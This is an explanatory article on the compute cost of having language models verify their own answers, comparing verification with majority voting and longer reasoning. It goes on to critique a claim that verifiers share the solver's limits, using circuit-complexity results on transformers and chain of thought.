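# Whether language models gain from checking their own answers at a fixed compute budget

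## What does it cost a language model to check an answer?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. People use these models to solve mathematics problems, write software and answer questions, and some of the answers are wrong. An obvious remedy is to have the same model, or another one, judge an answer, criticise it or rank it against other answers. But checking uses computation that could instead go towards another attempt at the problem, or a longer one. Whether self-checking is worthwhile therefore depends on how much computation it uses as well as how accurate it is.

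Some doubts about self-checking concern whether a model can catch its own errors, rather than how much compute the check uses. If a checker built like the solver has the same limit on what it can compute in one pass, it may fail wherever the solver fails. But a model can also make a mistake on a problem it is able to solve, and a check might catch that mistake. The check uses the same amount of compute in both cases.

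### Tokens, passes and operations

Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. OpenAI estimates that 100 tokens of English make about 75 words. To write one token, the computer runs the network over the text so far, which is called a pass. The computer adds the token to the text and then starts another pass, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes, one after another.

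Answers have grown long because models often do better when they write out their reasoning first. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, give the example of a parking lot with three cars in it when two more arrive. A model could reply "5" at once, using one token. With a suitable prompt, it first writes that there are three cars already, that two more arrive and that 3 + 2 = 5, and then gives the answer, using a few dozen tokens. On hard problems the reasoning can run to many thousands of tokens. Some providers hide it from the user, but the computer still has to produce it.

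The amount of computation a language model needs per token depends on the size of its network. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and each one takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) therefore estimates that a network with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, or 8 trillion for a 500-token answer.

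N has to be the number of active parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, a gating function sends each token to a few sub-networks and leaves the rest unused (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026). The larger model in DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion per token. It therefore needs about 98 billion operations per token, not the 3.2 trillion that counting all its parameters would give.

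The 2N rule also omits attention, the step in which the network relates each token to the earlier ones, and the compute for this step grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues give it a separate term, 2 × layers × text length × width, where the width is how many numbers the network carries for each token. In a network of standard proportions, this term equals 2N when the text length is twelve times the width, which is about 49,000 tokens for a width of 4,096. The 2N rule is a fair guide for texts well below that length, but attention takes up most of the compute for texts far above it.

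Reading a token takes a language model about as many operations as writing one. The model can read a whole prompt at once, but it must write one token at a time.

### Written verdicts and bare scores

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether an answer is correct. In self-verification, the same model produces the answer and checks it. A generative verifier writes out reasoning about the answer before giving a verdict, so checking an answer takes about as much compute as producing one. A discriminative verifier uses less compute, roughly the amount needed to read the answer once, because it outputs a score directly.

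Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured the compute used to write and check solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Their 32-billion-parameter solver used 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations to write 32 solutions to a problem. A generative verifier of the same size used 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations to write one check of each solution, about 1.5 times as many as the solver. A discriminative verifier used 4.1 × 10¹⁴ operations to score all 32 solutions, about 2 percent as many as the solver.

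The discriminative verifier used so little compute partly because it skipped the written reasoning and partly because it had only 1.5 billion parameters. By the 2N rule, a scorer as large as the solver, such as the solver itself, would need about 21 times as much compute to read the same text, or over 40 percent of the compute used for solving.

### Choosing, revising, releasing

A check's purpose matters as much as its form. The most common purpose is to choose among answers. In best-of-N, a system samples N answers and returns the one that a verifier scores highest.

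A check can also be used to revise an answer: a critic describes what is wrong with it, and the solver writes a new one. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counts seven model calls for three rounds of Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own work. The first answer takes one call, and each round takes two, one for the critique and one for the rewrite.

A check can also be used to decide whether to give an answer at all. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, studied a system that rewrites a solver's answer as a series of explicit steps, has language models judge the steps, then either certifies the answer or declines to give one. On 100 graduate-level science questions, 56.3 percent of the solver's first answers were right. Among certified answers the figure was 87.6 percent, but the system certified an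 answer in only 35 percent of attempts. Accuracy rose because the system declined to answer in doubtful cases, not because it solved more problems. That may be well worth the extra compute where a wrong answer does harm. But accuracy on certified answers should not be ranked against accuracy on all questions, because the two measure different things.

### What else the budget could buy

The simplest alternative to checking an answer is to sample several answers to the same question and return the most common one, a method called majority voting or self-consistency. Wang and colleagues proposed it on the intuition that different lines of correct reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. When they sampled 40 answers per question on a set of grade-school word problems, the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose to 74.4 percent,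 from 56.5 percent with a single attempt.

Counting the votes takes almost no compute, so nearly the whole budget goes into attempts. But if a model makes the same mistake most of the time, the wrong answer wins the vote. Majority voting also needs answers that a program can match against each other, such as a number or an option letter, so it does not work for essays.

The compute used for a check could also go toward one longer attempt. Montgomery and colleagues cut their solver's reasoning off at various lengths, from zero to 16,384 tokens, and found that each doubling of the length raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems by a roughly equal amount. But a long attempt can include checking, because models trained to reason at length often test a result and backtrack within a single answer. An experimenter has little control over how many tokens go to that, so comparing checking with longer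 reasoning partly means comparing a separate check with one inside the attempt.

### The cost formula

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, put solving and checking on one bill. Suppose a model with P parameters writes S solutions of T_S tokens each, and then writes V checks of every solution, each T_V tokens long. At 2P operations per token the total is

2P × (T_S × S + T_V × S × V).

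Let λ (lambda) be the length of a check relative to a solution, T_V / T_S. Dividing by the cost of one solution, 2P × T_S, leaves

C = S(1 + λV).

C is the compute budget in units of one unchecked solution. Majority voting uses no checks, so V = 0 and C equals S.

In their main experiments, Singhi and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tokens for a solution and 2,048 for a check, so the ratio λ was 2. Checks got the higher limit because a good check went through the solution step by step and ended up longer than the solution. They sampled up to 32 checks per solution. If generating one solution takes one unit of compute, a solution with 32 checks takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units, and 16 such solutions take 1,040. The same compute would produce 1,040 unchecked solutions.

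The bill for 16 solutions varies enormously with the kind of check:

| Check on each of 16 solutions | λ | V | Total cost C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority voting) | – | 0 | 16 |
| One score from a small discriminative verifier, at the price Montgomery and colleagues measured | 0.02 | 1 | about 16.3 |
| One written check as long as the solution | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| One written check twice as long | 2 | 1 | 48 |
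| 32 written checks, each twice as long | 2 | 32 | 1,040 |

For the small verifier in the table, λ has to be a ratio of operations instead of tokens, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model uses far less compute per token than a 32-billion-parameter model. The original formula assumes that one model both solves and verifies. When the models differ, the formula needs a separate parameter count for each. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) calculates the combined compute of solver and verifier this way.

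### Coverage, the limit on choosing

Sampling fewer solutions also lowers the chance that at least one is right. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct. Other papers call this pass@N. If a method only selects from the sampled answers, its accuracy cannot exceed coverage, however good its verifier. Revision can exceed this limit because it writes new answers, but it can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one (a harmful flip).

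If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a problem that a model gets right once in a hundred tries, 16 attempts have about a 15 percent chance of including a correct answer, and 1,040 attempts are almost certain to include one.

But a model may generate a correct answer and still not return it. Those 1,040 attempts would include about ten correct answers, and any mistake that appeared eleven times would beat them in a vote. On high-school competition problems, Brown and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 reached coverage of 82.9 percent with 100 samples and 98.44 percent with 10,000. Over the same range, the biggest improvement from either voting or trained scoring models was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. A verifier that could pick out the rare correct answers could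 have added more than fifty percentage points.

So the budget pulls in two directions. More attempts raise coverage, while more checks may help a system to find what is already there.

### Equal solutions or equal compute

Many published comparisons have avoided this trade-off by not counting the computation used for checks. For example, an experimenter might draw 16 solutions per problem, compare a majority vote among them with a verifier that checks each one 32 times, and report both results under "16 solutions". The verifier may well score higher, but at λ = 2, where a check takes twice as much computation as a solution, it has used 65 times as much computation as the majority vote.

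The same chart is also misleading when used to compare how many solutions each method needs for a given accuracy. In Singhi and colleagues' plot of accuracy against the number of solutions, a verifier that checked each solution 32 times needed only a quarter as many solutions as voting to reach the same accuracy. But by their own formula, each checked solution took 65 times as much compute as an unchecked one, so the verifier used about 16 times as much compute as voting.

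The remedy is to compare methods at equal total compute, including the compute used for checking. Mirzaei's procedure shows how to do this when a method's compute use is hard to match directly. He drew a pool of 16 attempts per question, took repeated random subsets of it, and measured the accuracy of majority voting for every number of attempts from one to 16. Another method beats voting only if its accuracy is above this curve at the number of tokens it uses. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems, the curve starts at 70.1 percent with 297 tokens and ends at 80.9 percent with 4,749. Suppose a checking method scored 75 percent on the same problems using 1,784 tokens. It would be about five points better than a single attempt but about three points worse than voting, which reaches 78.3 percent with the same number of tokens.

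### What a count of output tokens misses

Mirzaei counts only the tokens that a model writes, as do Singhi and colleagues in their formula. This favors checking, because a verifier also has to read the solution it judges. In Mirzaei's runs, sampling eight answers and asking the model to pick the best used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens for every output token. Voting used 0.22 to 0.37, because the model reads only the question for each attempt.

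In a system with many checking steps, counting input tokens as well as output tokens can more than double the measured compute. The verifier that Gupta and colleagues tested wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per problem and read 71,628, while one attempt by the solver wrote 5,284 and read 795. One run of the verifier therefore equals about 8 solver attempts if only output counts and about 19 if input counts too, so a fair comparison would give voting 8 or 19 attempts. Neither number is exact, because input tokens usually take less compute to process than output tokens, and a system can store and reuse the work of reading text it has already processed.

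Montgomery and colleagues measured delay by timing their 32-billion-parameter solver on a single Nvidia H100 chip. One solution took 273 seconds and four took 288, because the chip worked on them at the same time. With 32 solutions, the chip was nearing its capacity and took 1,434 seconds. Writing two checks of each of the 32 took another 3,424 seconds, while the small discriminative verifier took 1.66 seconds.

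Independent attempts can run in parallel, so with enough hardware, a vote among sixteen takes little longer than the slowest attempt. Checks on different solutions can also run in parallel once the solutions exist. Revision has to run in sequence, because each critique needs an answer to criticise and each rewrite needs a finished critique. Three rounds of revision therefore make the user wait for seven consecutive calls, one for the first answer and two for each round.

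## Why might a checker fail wherever the solver fails?

Even a check that uses little compute is wasted if the checker cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that this happens on tasks above a certain complexity. A language model performs a limited amount of computation on a given prompt, and some tasks need more. A second model of the same kind has the same limit, so it cannot judge the first model's answer to such a task either. If they are right, moving compute between attempts and checks makes no difference on those tasks.

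### From a count of operations to a theorem

The argument starts from the amount of computation attention needs. A prompt of N tokens has about N² pairs of tokens, and a network of width d needs about N² × d operations to compare them all. This is written O(N²d), where the O indicates a rate of growth and leaves out constant factors and smaller terms. Sikka and Sikka mention another term, N × d², but drop it because prompts can now run to a million tokens. They take N²d as the amount of computation in a whole pass.

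This amount of computation does not depend on what the prompt asks. In one test, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, used 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations on each 17-token input, whether the prompt asked for an explanation of renewable energy or the answer to an algebra puzzle.

A task cannot be completed in fewer steps than it requires, so the model cannot carry out one that needs more than N²d steps. It will still produce an answer, which may be right by accident. Sikka and Sikka count the answer as a hallucination whether it is right or wrong, although the word usually means a false statement presented as fact.

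Their Theorem 1 generalizes this to any prompt of N tokens that contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is the size of the task and is smaller than N. According to the theorem, a language model given such a prompt, or an agent that uses one to carry out tasks, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response".

They give three main examples:

- **Listing strings.** The task is to list every string of k tokens over a set of n tokens. There are n^k of them, so even with two tokens the list doubles each time k rises by one.
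- **Multiplying matrices.** A matrix is a table of numbers. Each entry in the product of two n-by-n matrices takes n multiplications, and the product has n² entries, so the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications.
- **Confirming a shortest tour.** One agent proposes a route through 20 cities and back to the start, and a second agent has to confirm that no route is shorter. There are 19!/2 possible routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, and the second agent would have to compare the proposal with all of them.

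The tour example implies that a language model can be given tasks whose results no language model can verify. If one agent solves a task that takes n³ steps or more and a second agent checks the solution, the second agent also has only N²d operations, and a reliable check would in general take at least as long as the task. The argument is weakest at "in general", because some answers take far fewer steps to check than to find.

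Near the end of their paper, Sikka and Sikka concede that several models working together can do more than one. This is hard to reconcile with the corollary, because a solver and a verifier are two models working together. However, they doubt that reasoning models can overcome the limit by writing out long reasoning before they answer.

The paper drew little attention until the magazine WIRED covered it in January 2026. Landymore's article for the news site Futurism, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, then described it as claiming to prove a hard limit on AI agents. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP who co-wrote the paper, had told WIRED that there was no way agents could be reliable. But he also said that developers can build components around a language model that overcome its limits. That claim is much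 weaker than the headline, and it leaves open whether a checker could be one of those components.

### Counting the operations again

The measured count of 109 billion operations does not fit the formula N²d. For 17 tokens, N² is 289, so the width d would have to be about 378 million, while widths are normally in the thousands. At a width of 4,096, N²d is about 1.2 million, roughly 92,000 times too small.

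The rule of two operations per parameter per token fits well. Dividing the measured number by 17 and then by two gives 3.21 billion, in line with the "3B" in the model's name. In a prompt this short, nearly all the work is multiplying each token's numbers by the network's parameters, and N²d leaves that work out.

A pass still has a ceiling, then, but a far higher one. The matrix example does not reach even the lower ceiling. The prompt has to contain both matrices, and at one token per entry they take up at least 2n² tokens. Setting N to 2n² turns N²d into 4n⁴d, which is larger than n³ for every n:

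| Matrix size | Tokens in the prompt, at least | Multiplications by the schoolbook method | N²d at a width of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| 100 by 100 | 20,000 | 1 million | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| 1,000 by 1,000 | 2 million | 1 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |

The margin grows with the size of the matrices. Sikka and Sikka expect the model to fail once the matrices have more rows and columns than there are distinct tokens in the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a matrix would have 10 billion entries. That is ten thousand times what fits into a prompt of a million tokens, so the model would fail, but only because the question would not fit in the prompt.

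One could get around this by describing huge matrices in a few words, for instance with a rule that generates their entries, so that N stays small while n³ grows. But the product still has n² entries, and the model needs at least one pass to write each one. At the Llama model's 6.4 billion operations per token, those passes supply more than n³ operations until n exceeds 6.4 billion.

Listing strings is similar, because each string takes at least one more pass, so the total computation grows with the list. The list may well be too long for anyone to wait for, but that is equally true when an ordinary program prints it. Sikka and Sikka also include a variant in which the task is only to count these strings. This is easy because the answer is n^k, which takes k − 1 multiplications.

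The tour is a better example because the answer is short and the number of routes is enormous. But a verifier doesn't have to check every route individually. Michael Held and Richard Karp published a faster exact method in 1962. If two partial routes have visited the same cities and ended in the same place, only the shorter one can belong to the best tour. The method therefore stores the length of the shortest route from the start through each set of cities, for each city in the set where the route could end. It begins with sets of one city and calculates each new length from the stored lengths for sets with one city fewer.

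The Held-Karp method takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities. With 20 cities that is 4.2 × 10⁸ steps, and the number of routes is about 145 million times larger. In Sikka and Sikka's example, the verifier may not use precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations. Held-Karp uses none of these, and its result is exact.

A prompt that gives the distance between every pair of 20 cities contains 190 distances, so it has at least 190 tokens. One pass of the Llama model over that prompt takes about 1.2 × 10¹² operations, about 2,900 times as many as Held-Karp needs. The operation count therefore does not rule out confirming the tour in a single pass.

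With 40 cities, the Held-Karp algorithm needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ steps, roughly 350 times as many as one pass over the 780 distances provides. It is much harder to determine whether a quicker method exists for 40 cities.

### What it takes to show that a task is hard

All three examples treat the running time of a familiar method as the least time the task could take. Counting a method's steps gives its running time, but proving that no method is faster requires ruling out all possible algorithms, including those nobody has thought of. Computer scientists call such a result a lower bound.

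A familiar method can take far more operations than necessary, as matrix multiplication shows. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n×n matrices takes n³ multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that needs only about n^2.81 operations. Later work had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). Many researchers expected the true value to be 2, the lowest possible exponent because any method has to produce n² entries.

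For matrix multiplication, n³ was never a lower bound. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) soon gave an explicit algorithm. In November another AI-generated proof from OpenAI showed that no method can achieve a lower exponent. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, n³ is a billion and n^(9/4) is about 5.6 million. Those figures leave out constant factors, which may be large enough to make the new method useless in practice.

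The second proof was the bigger surprise. As Maier explains, earlier lower bounds were only constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n², which leave the exponent at 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) writes that he had not expected a lower bound with an exponent above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP is the field's most famous open conjecture, and it means that for some problems, finding a solution is fundamentally harder than checking one.

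It has been hard to prove lower limits on circuit size even for very simple tasks, such as deciding whether any item occurs twice in a list. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), from the website Go Check Yourself, builds on part of OpenAI's November proof to show that logic circuits for this task must grow slightly faster than the list. The complexity theorists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams described even modest bounds like this one as a long-standing barrier.

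Sikka and Sikka offer no lower bounds for their examples. Their proof of Theorem 1 relies instead on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, the theorem is that if one time limit grows sufficiently faster than another, as n² does compared with n, then some yes-or-no problem can be solved within the larger limit but not the smaller.

The usual proof constructs such a problem. The input is the text of a program, and the question is whether that program, when run on its own text, answers "no" within the smaller time limit. A computer with somewhat more time can find out by running the program until it answers or reaches the limit. But no program can always answer the question correctly within the smaller limit, because it would be wrong when given its own text. If it answers "no", the correct answer is "yes", and if it answers "yes", the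 correct answer is "no".

So for any time limit, some problems need more time. The theorem does not show that matrix multiplication, finding the shortest tour or any other everyday task is one of them. Each task needs its own lower bound, and nobody has proved even that the time to find the shortest tour must grow faster than every fixed power of the number of cities.

Researchers often fill such gaps with conjectures, which can turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is, roughly, the conjecture that a standard family of logic puzzles takes exponential time to solve. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how many claims about hard problems rested on it. An OpenAI system disproved the hypothesis in October 2026.

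One of Sikka and Sikka's examples needs no lower bound. They imagine a prompt that tells the model to perform more operations than it performs on a prompt of that length, which it cannot do in a single pass. But people rarely care how many operations a model performs, as long as the answer is right.

A lower bound of this kind applies to methods that are right on every input, so even a proved one would not show that a model's answers are wrong. A model that fails on some inputs can still be right on most of those it gets, because many are easy or resemble problems it was trained on. The theorem avoids this difficulty only because it counts accidentally right answers as hallucinations. By that standard, a verifier that accepted 90 percent of right answers and rejected 90 percent of wrong ones would count as a failure, although it would be very useful for choosing among sampled answers.

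Nor can a ceiling explain the errors that a model makes on problems it solves in other attempts.

### The limit on depth

A better-founded limit on a single pass is the number of operations that can follow one another. Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of network with a fixed stack of layers. The computer can process all the tokens within a layer at the same time, but each layer needs the output of the one before it. A longer prompt increases the work in each layer but not the number of layers.

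This matters for tasks in which each step depends on the last. Suppose a prompt lists rules such as "if A then B" and "if B then C" in scrambled order, and a model must decide whether the last statement in the chain follows from the first. Following the chain one rule at a time takes as many stages as there are rules. A network could use fewer stages by joining neighboring rules, so that "if A then B" and "if B then C" become "if A then C", and then joining the results. Each round doubles the distance covered, so 1,000 rules take about ten rounds and a million take about twenty. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the chain while the number of layers stays fixed, so unless there is a faster method, any given network will be unable to solve a long enough chain in one pass.

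Complexity theorists study this question with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that pass on ones and zeros. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) compares depth to the running time of a program on an ideal, fully parallel computer. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) compares width to the resources needed at each stage.

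The class that matters here is TC⁰. It contains the problems that circuits can solve under three conditions:

- The depth is the same for every input length.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.
- The gates are threshold gates, which count the ones among their inputs and compare the total with a set number.

A threshold gate that tests for "at most three ones" outputs 0 on the input 110011, which has four. A single gate can take any number of inputs, so it can compute the majority of a million bits in one step. TC⁰ circuits can therefore do a lot of computation, as long as little of it has to happen in sequence.

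Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one pass of a transformer can be computed in TC⁰. They mainly assume that the numbers inside the network are short, with a digit count that grows only logarithmically with prompt length. Each layer then does arithmetic on short numbers and adds up results across the tokens. Threshold circuits can do both at a fixed depth, so the total depth is also fixed when the number of layers is.

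They also showed that one small program can write out the circuit for every prompt length. Without that condition, TC⁰ would include some problems that no algorithm can solve, so comparing it with real computers would mean little. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to numbers far more precise than any practical system uses, so adding digits would not remove the limit.

Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to how much of a transformer's computation runs in parallel, and they suggest that any equally parallel design will probably have a similar limit. That parallelism also made transformers successful, because it lets developers train them at enormous scale.

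Several familiar tasks are probably out of reach for a single pass:

- working out whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" (Horn-clause satisfiability)
- deciding whether a grammar given in the prompt can produce a given sentence
- deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a set of logical constraints (SAT)

The tasks are only "probably" out of reach because these results also depend on unproved conjectures. The first two tasks are out of reach if TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that computers can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. Almost all complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller, but *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of OpenAI's AI-generated results as of October 7, 2026, includes no proof of this among its 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science.

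Even for some tasks that look very sequential, we don't know whether TC⁰ circuits can solve them. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) leaves this open for working out which topics a student has mastered, when the topics form a tree and mastery of each depends on its prerequisites.

The limit on SAT depends on the weaker assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A proof of P ≠ NP would establish this, because every problem in TC⁰ is also in P. In late November 2026, Aaronson wrote that he now felt such a proof was not far off.

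Sikka and Sikka's examples divide differently under the depth limit than under a count of operations. Matrix multiplication is in TC⁰ because all n² entries can be computed in parallel, each with one round of multiplications followed by a sum. Confirming that a tour is the shortest is outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ is smaller than NP. Their conclusion about the tour therefore probably holds for a single pass when the number of cities is large enough, but not for the reason they give.

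One version of the claim that a checker has the same limit as the solver is sound. A discriminative verifier needs only one pass, so the limit applies to it directly. If judging the answers to some task correctly lies outside TC⁰, no such verifier can do it reliably at every problem size. Adding a second one-pass verifier after the first does not remove the limit, because two stacks of 30 layers make a stack of 60, which is still a fixed number. The same is true of any number of verifiers that stays fixed as the problems grow.

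It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because the limit applies to large enough inputs and the proof does not establish how large that is for any particular model. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer may solve small cases of all these tasks. For example, a network with dozens of layers may have no trouble with a chain of five rules.

The other restriction matters more for language models as people use them. The proof covers a network that reads an input and gives one output, so it does not apply to a language model that writes more than one token, because the model reads back the tokens it has already written.

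## Can written-out reasoning or an easier check get past the limit?

A language model can't follow a chain of rules such as "if A then B" and "if B then C" in a single pass once the chain is long enough. Writing down each conclusion and reading it back helps. After the model writes "B", the next pass only has to find the rule that starts with B and write "C". A chain of 1,000 rules then takes about 1,000 tokens, but no more layers than a chain of five.

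Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this an increase in "effective depth", because the depth of the whole computation grows with the length of the written text. They showed that writing out the steps helps even with school mathematics. Their proof assumes that TC⁰, the class of problems that limits a single pass, is smaller than the class NC¹, as most complexity theorists believe. Under that assumption, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot evaluate every arithmetic expression immediately after reading it, unless its width grows faster than any fixed power of the expression's length. But a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can evaluate them by writing out the working line by line, and one with four layers can solve systems of linear equations by eliminating one variable at a time.

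Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, found a more general construction in which a transformer writes one token for each gate of a circuit. For example, a circuit with inputs x and y might compute "y and not x". The first token is the value of "not x". For the second token, attention fetches that value and y, and the network combines them. If x is 0 and y is 1, the model writes 1 and then 1 again. A circuit with T gates takes T tokens, however deep it is, because each value the model writes is available to the first layer of the next pass.

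The tokens have to store these intermediate values. In an earlier experiment, a model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered at once, and Li and colleagues' theory explains why. The dots use as much compute as reasoning of the same length, but they don't store any intermediate values.

### What a given number of tokens buys

A Turing machine is an idealized computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time, and it can run any algorithm. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can imitate t steps of such a machine by writing t tokens. The tokens record what the machine wrote and how it moved. To find the symbol it needs next, the model adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads off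 what the machine wrote, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

The results depend on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input, n:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every task that takes one reading of the input and a fixed amount of memory, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
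| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

Logarithmically many tokens add so little because there are few texts of that length. If a model writes 20 tokens, each a 0 or a 1, there are about a million possible texts, and a circuit can try them all in parallel. It then keeps the one in which every token is what the network would have written. Li and colleagues used this argument to show that such short reasoning stays inside TC⁰.

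This means that on large enough problems, a verifier that writes a sentence or two of reasoning before its verdict is as limited by depth as one that outputs only a score. To get past the limit, its reasoning has to get longer as the problem gets larger.

A model can follow five cups through a long series of shuffles with about n tokens by writing down the cups' order after each shuffle. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the mathematical version of this task. The models solved it with written steps, but without them accuracy was mostly around 20 percent, the same as guessing among five options. Tasks in P can take more tokens than that. They include two that a single pass probably can't do: drawing conclusions from rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given sentence.

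These theorems rest on simplified transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions make small changes to the standard design and use idealized attention, which spreads evenly over some tokens and ignores the rest. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. The idealized attention does not seem essential, since Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they write.

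A bigger gap is that the theorems concern what some setting of the parameters could do, and training may not find that setting. "Any fixed power of n" can also be very large. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, n² is 100 million tokens.

### Two doubts about reasoning models

Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for doubting that long reasoning gets past the limit.

One objection is that each token still comes from a single pass, and the step that pass has to carry out may be too complex for it. Some steps are, but a model need not take them, because Merrill and Sabharwal's construction breaks any algorithm into steps that each fit into one pass. The objection therefore applies only when a model divides a task badly, by trying to do too much in one step.

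Their other argument, which is much better, is that many tasks require far more tokens than a model may use for reasoning. They cite experiments at Apple in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. A model that has to list the moves must write at least 2ⁿ − 1 of them for n disks, which is 1,023 for ten disks and over a million for twenty.

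An ordinary program can carry out the 420 million steps of the Held-Karp method for the 20-city tour in seconds. A language model that wrote one token per step would need 420 million tokens. Even the extreme cases of reasoning mentioned in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) run only to millions. The model might do several steps in one pass or find a better method, so this figure does not prove the task impossible. But it shows how a task that a program finishes in seconds can take too many tokens to be practical as written reasoning.

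### The least number of tokens a task needs

Proving the second doubt requires showing that a task needs many tokens whatever method the model uses. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple way to do this. If every algorithm for a task takes at least t steps, and one pass over n tokens takes about n² steps, then a model needs at least about t/n² passes. With fewer, running the model would itself be an algorithm that takes fewer than t steps. Each pass produces one token, so with n = 1,000 and t = n⁴ the model needs about a million tokens, ignoring constant factors.

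This is Sikka and Sikka's argument with the number of passes included. Like the original, it is weak because hardly anyone has proved a large enough t for a specific task. Even the proved bound for matrix multiplication does not help, because a single pass over a prompt containing both matrices already takes more steps than the bound requires.

Tomlinson and colleagues therefore count how much information can move through the network, instead of how many operations it performs. In their model of a transformer, if the text is split at any point, information about the earlier part can reach the later part in only two ways. The network can pass on a summary with a fixed number of bits, which it computes before it sees the later part. It can also look up individual tokens in the earlier part, but only a fixed number for each token it writes.

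One example task is deciding whether a string of digits has more ones than zeros. If the summary has two bits, it can take four values. Suppose there are five versions of the earlier part, which share a long stretch of filler with equally many zeros and ones but differ in five other digits. Those five digits include no zeros in the first version, one in the second, and so on up to four in the fifth.

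With five versions and four possible summaries, at least two versions must get the same summary. For example, the version with one zero and four ones might share a summary with the version with three zeros and two ones. If the same later part, with three zeros and two ones, follows both, then apart from the filler, the first string has six ones and four zeros, and the second has four ones and six zeros. The correct answer is "yes" for the first and "no" for the second.

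The model could still tell the strings apart by looking up the digits that differ. But if it writes few tokens, it makes few lookups, and one can arrange the filler so that every lookup lands on filler. The model then has identical information about both strings, so it writes the same tokens and gives the same answer for both, which is wrong for one of them. In Tomlinson and colleagues' construction, a model that has a two-bit summary, makes one lookup per token and writes only 100 tokens must fail on some string of 6,474 digits. To be right on every string, it must write a number of tokens proportional to the string's length.

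Tomlinson and colleagues proved similar bounds for two other tasks, including deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. Amiri and colleagues had earlier proved bounds of this kind for a different simplified transformer, in which each attention head reads one position at a time. In that model, deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones takes a number of reasoning tokens proportional to the string's length, while in Tomlinson and colleagues' model it takes none, because a one-bit summary is enough. So a bound proved for one simplified transformer may not hold for a real one.

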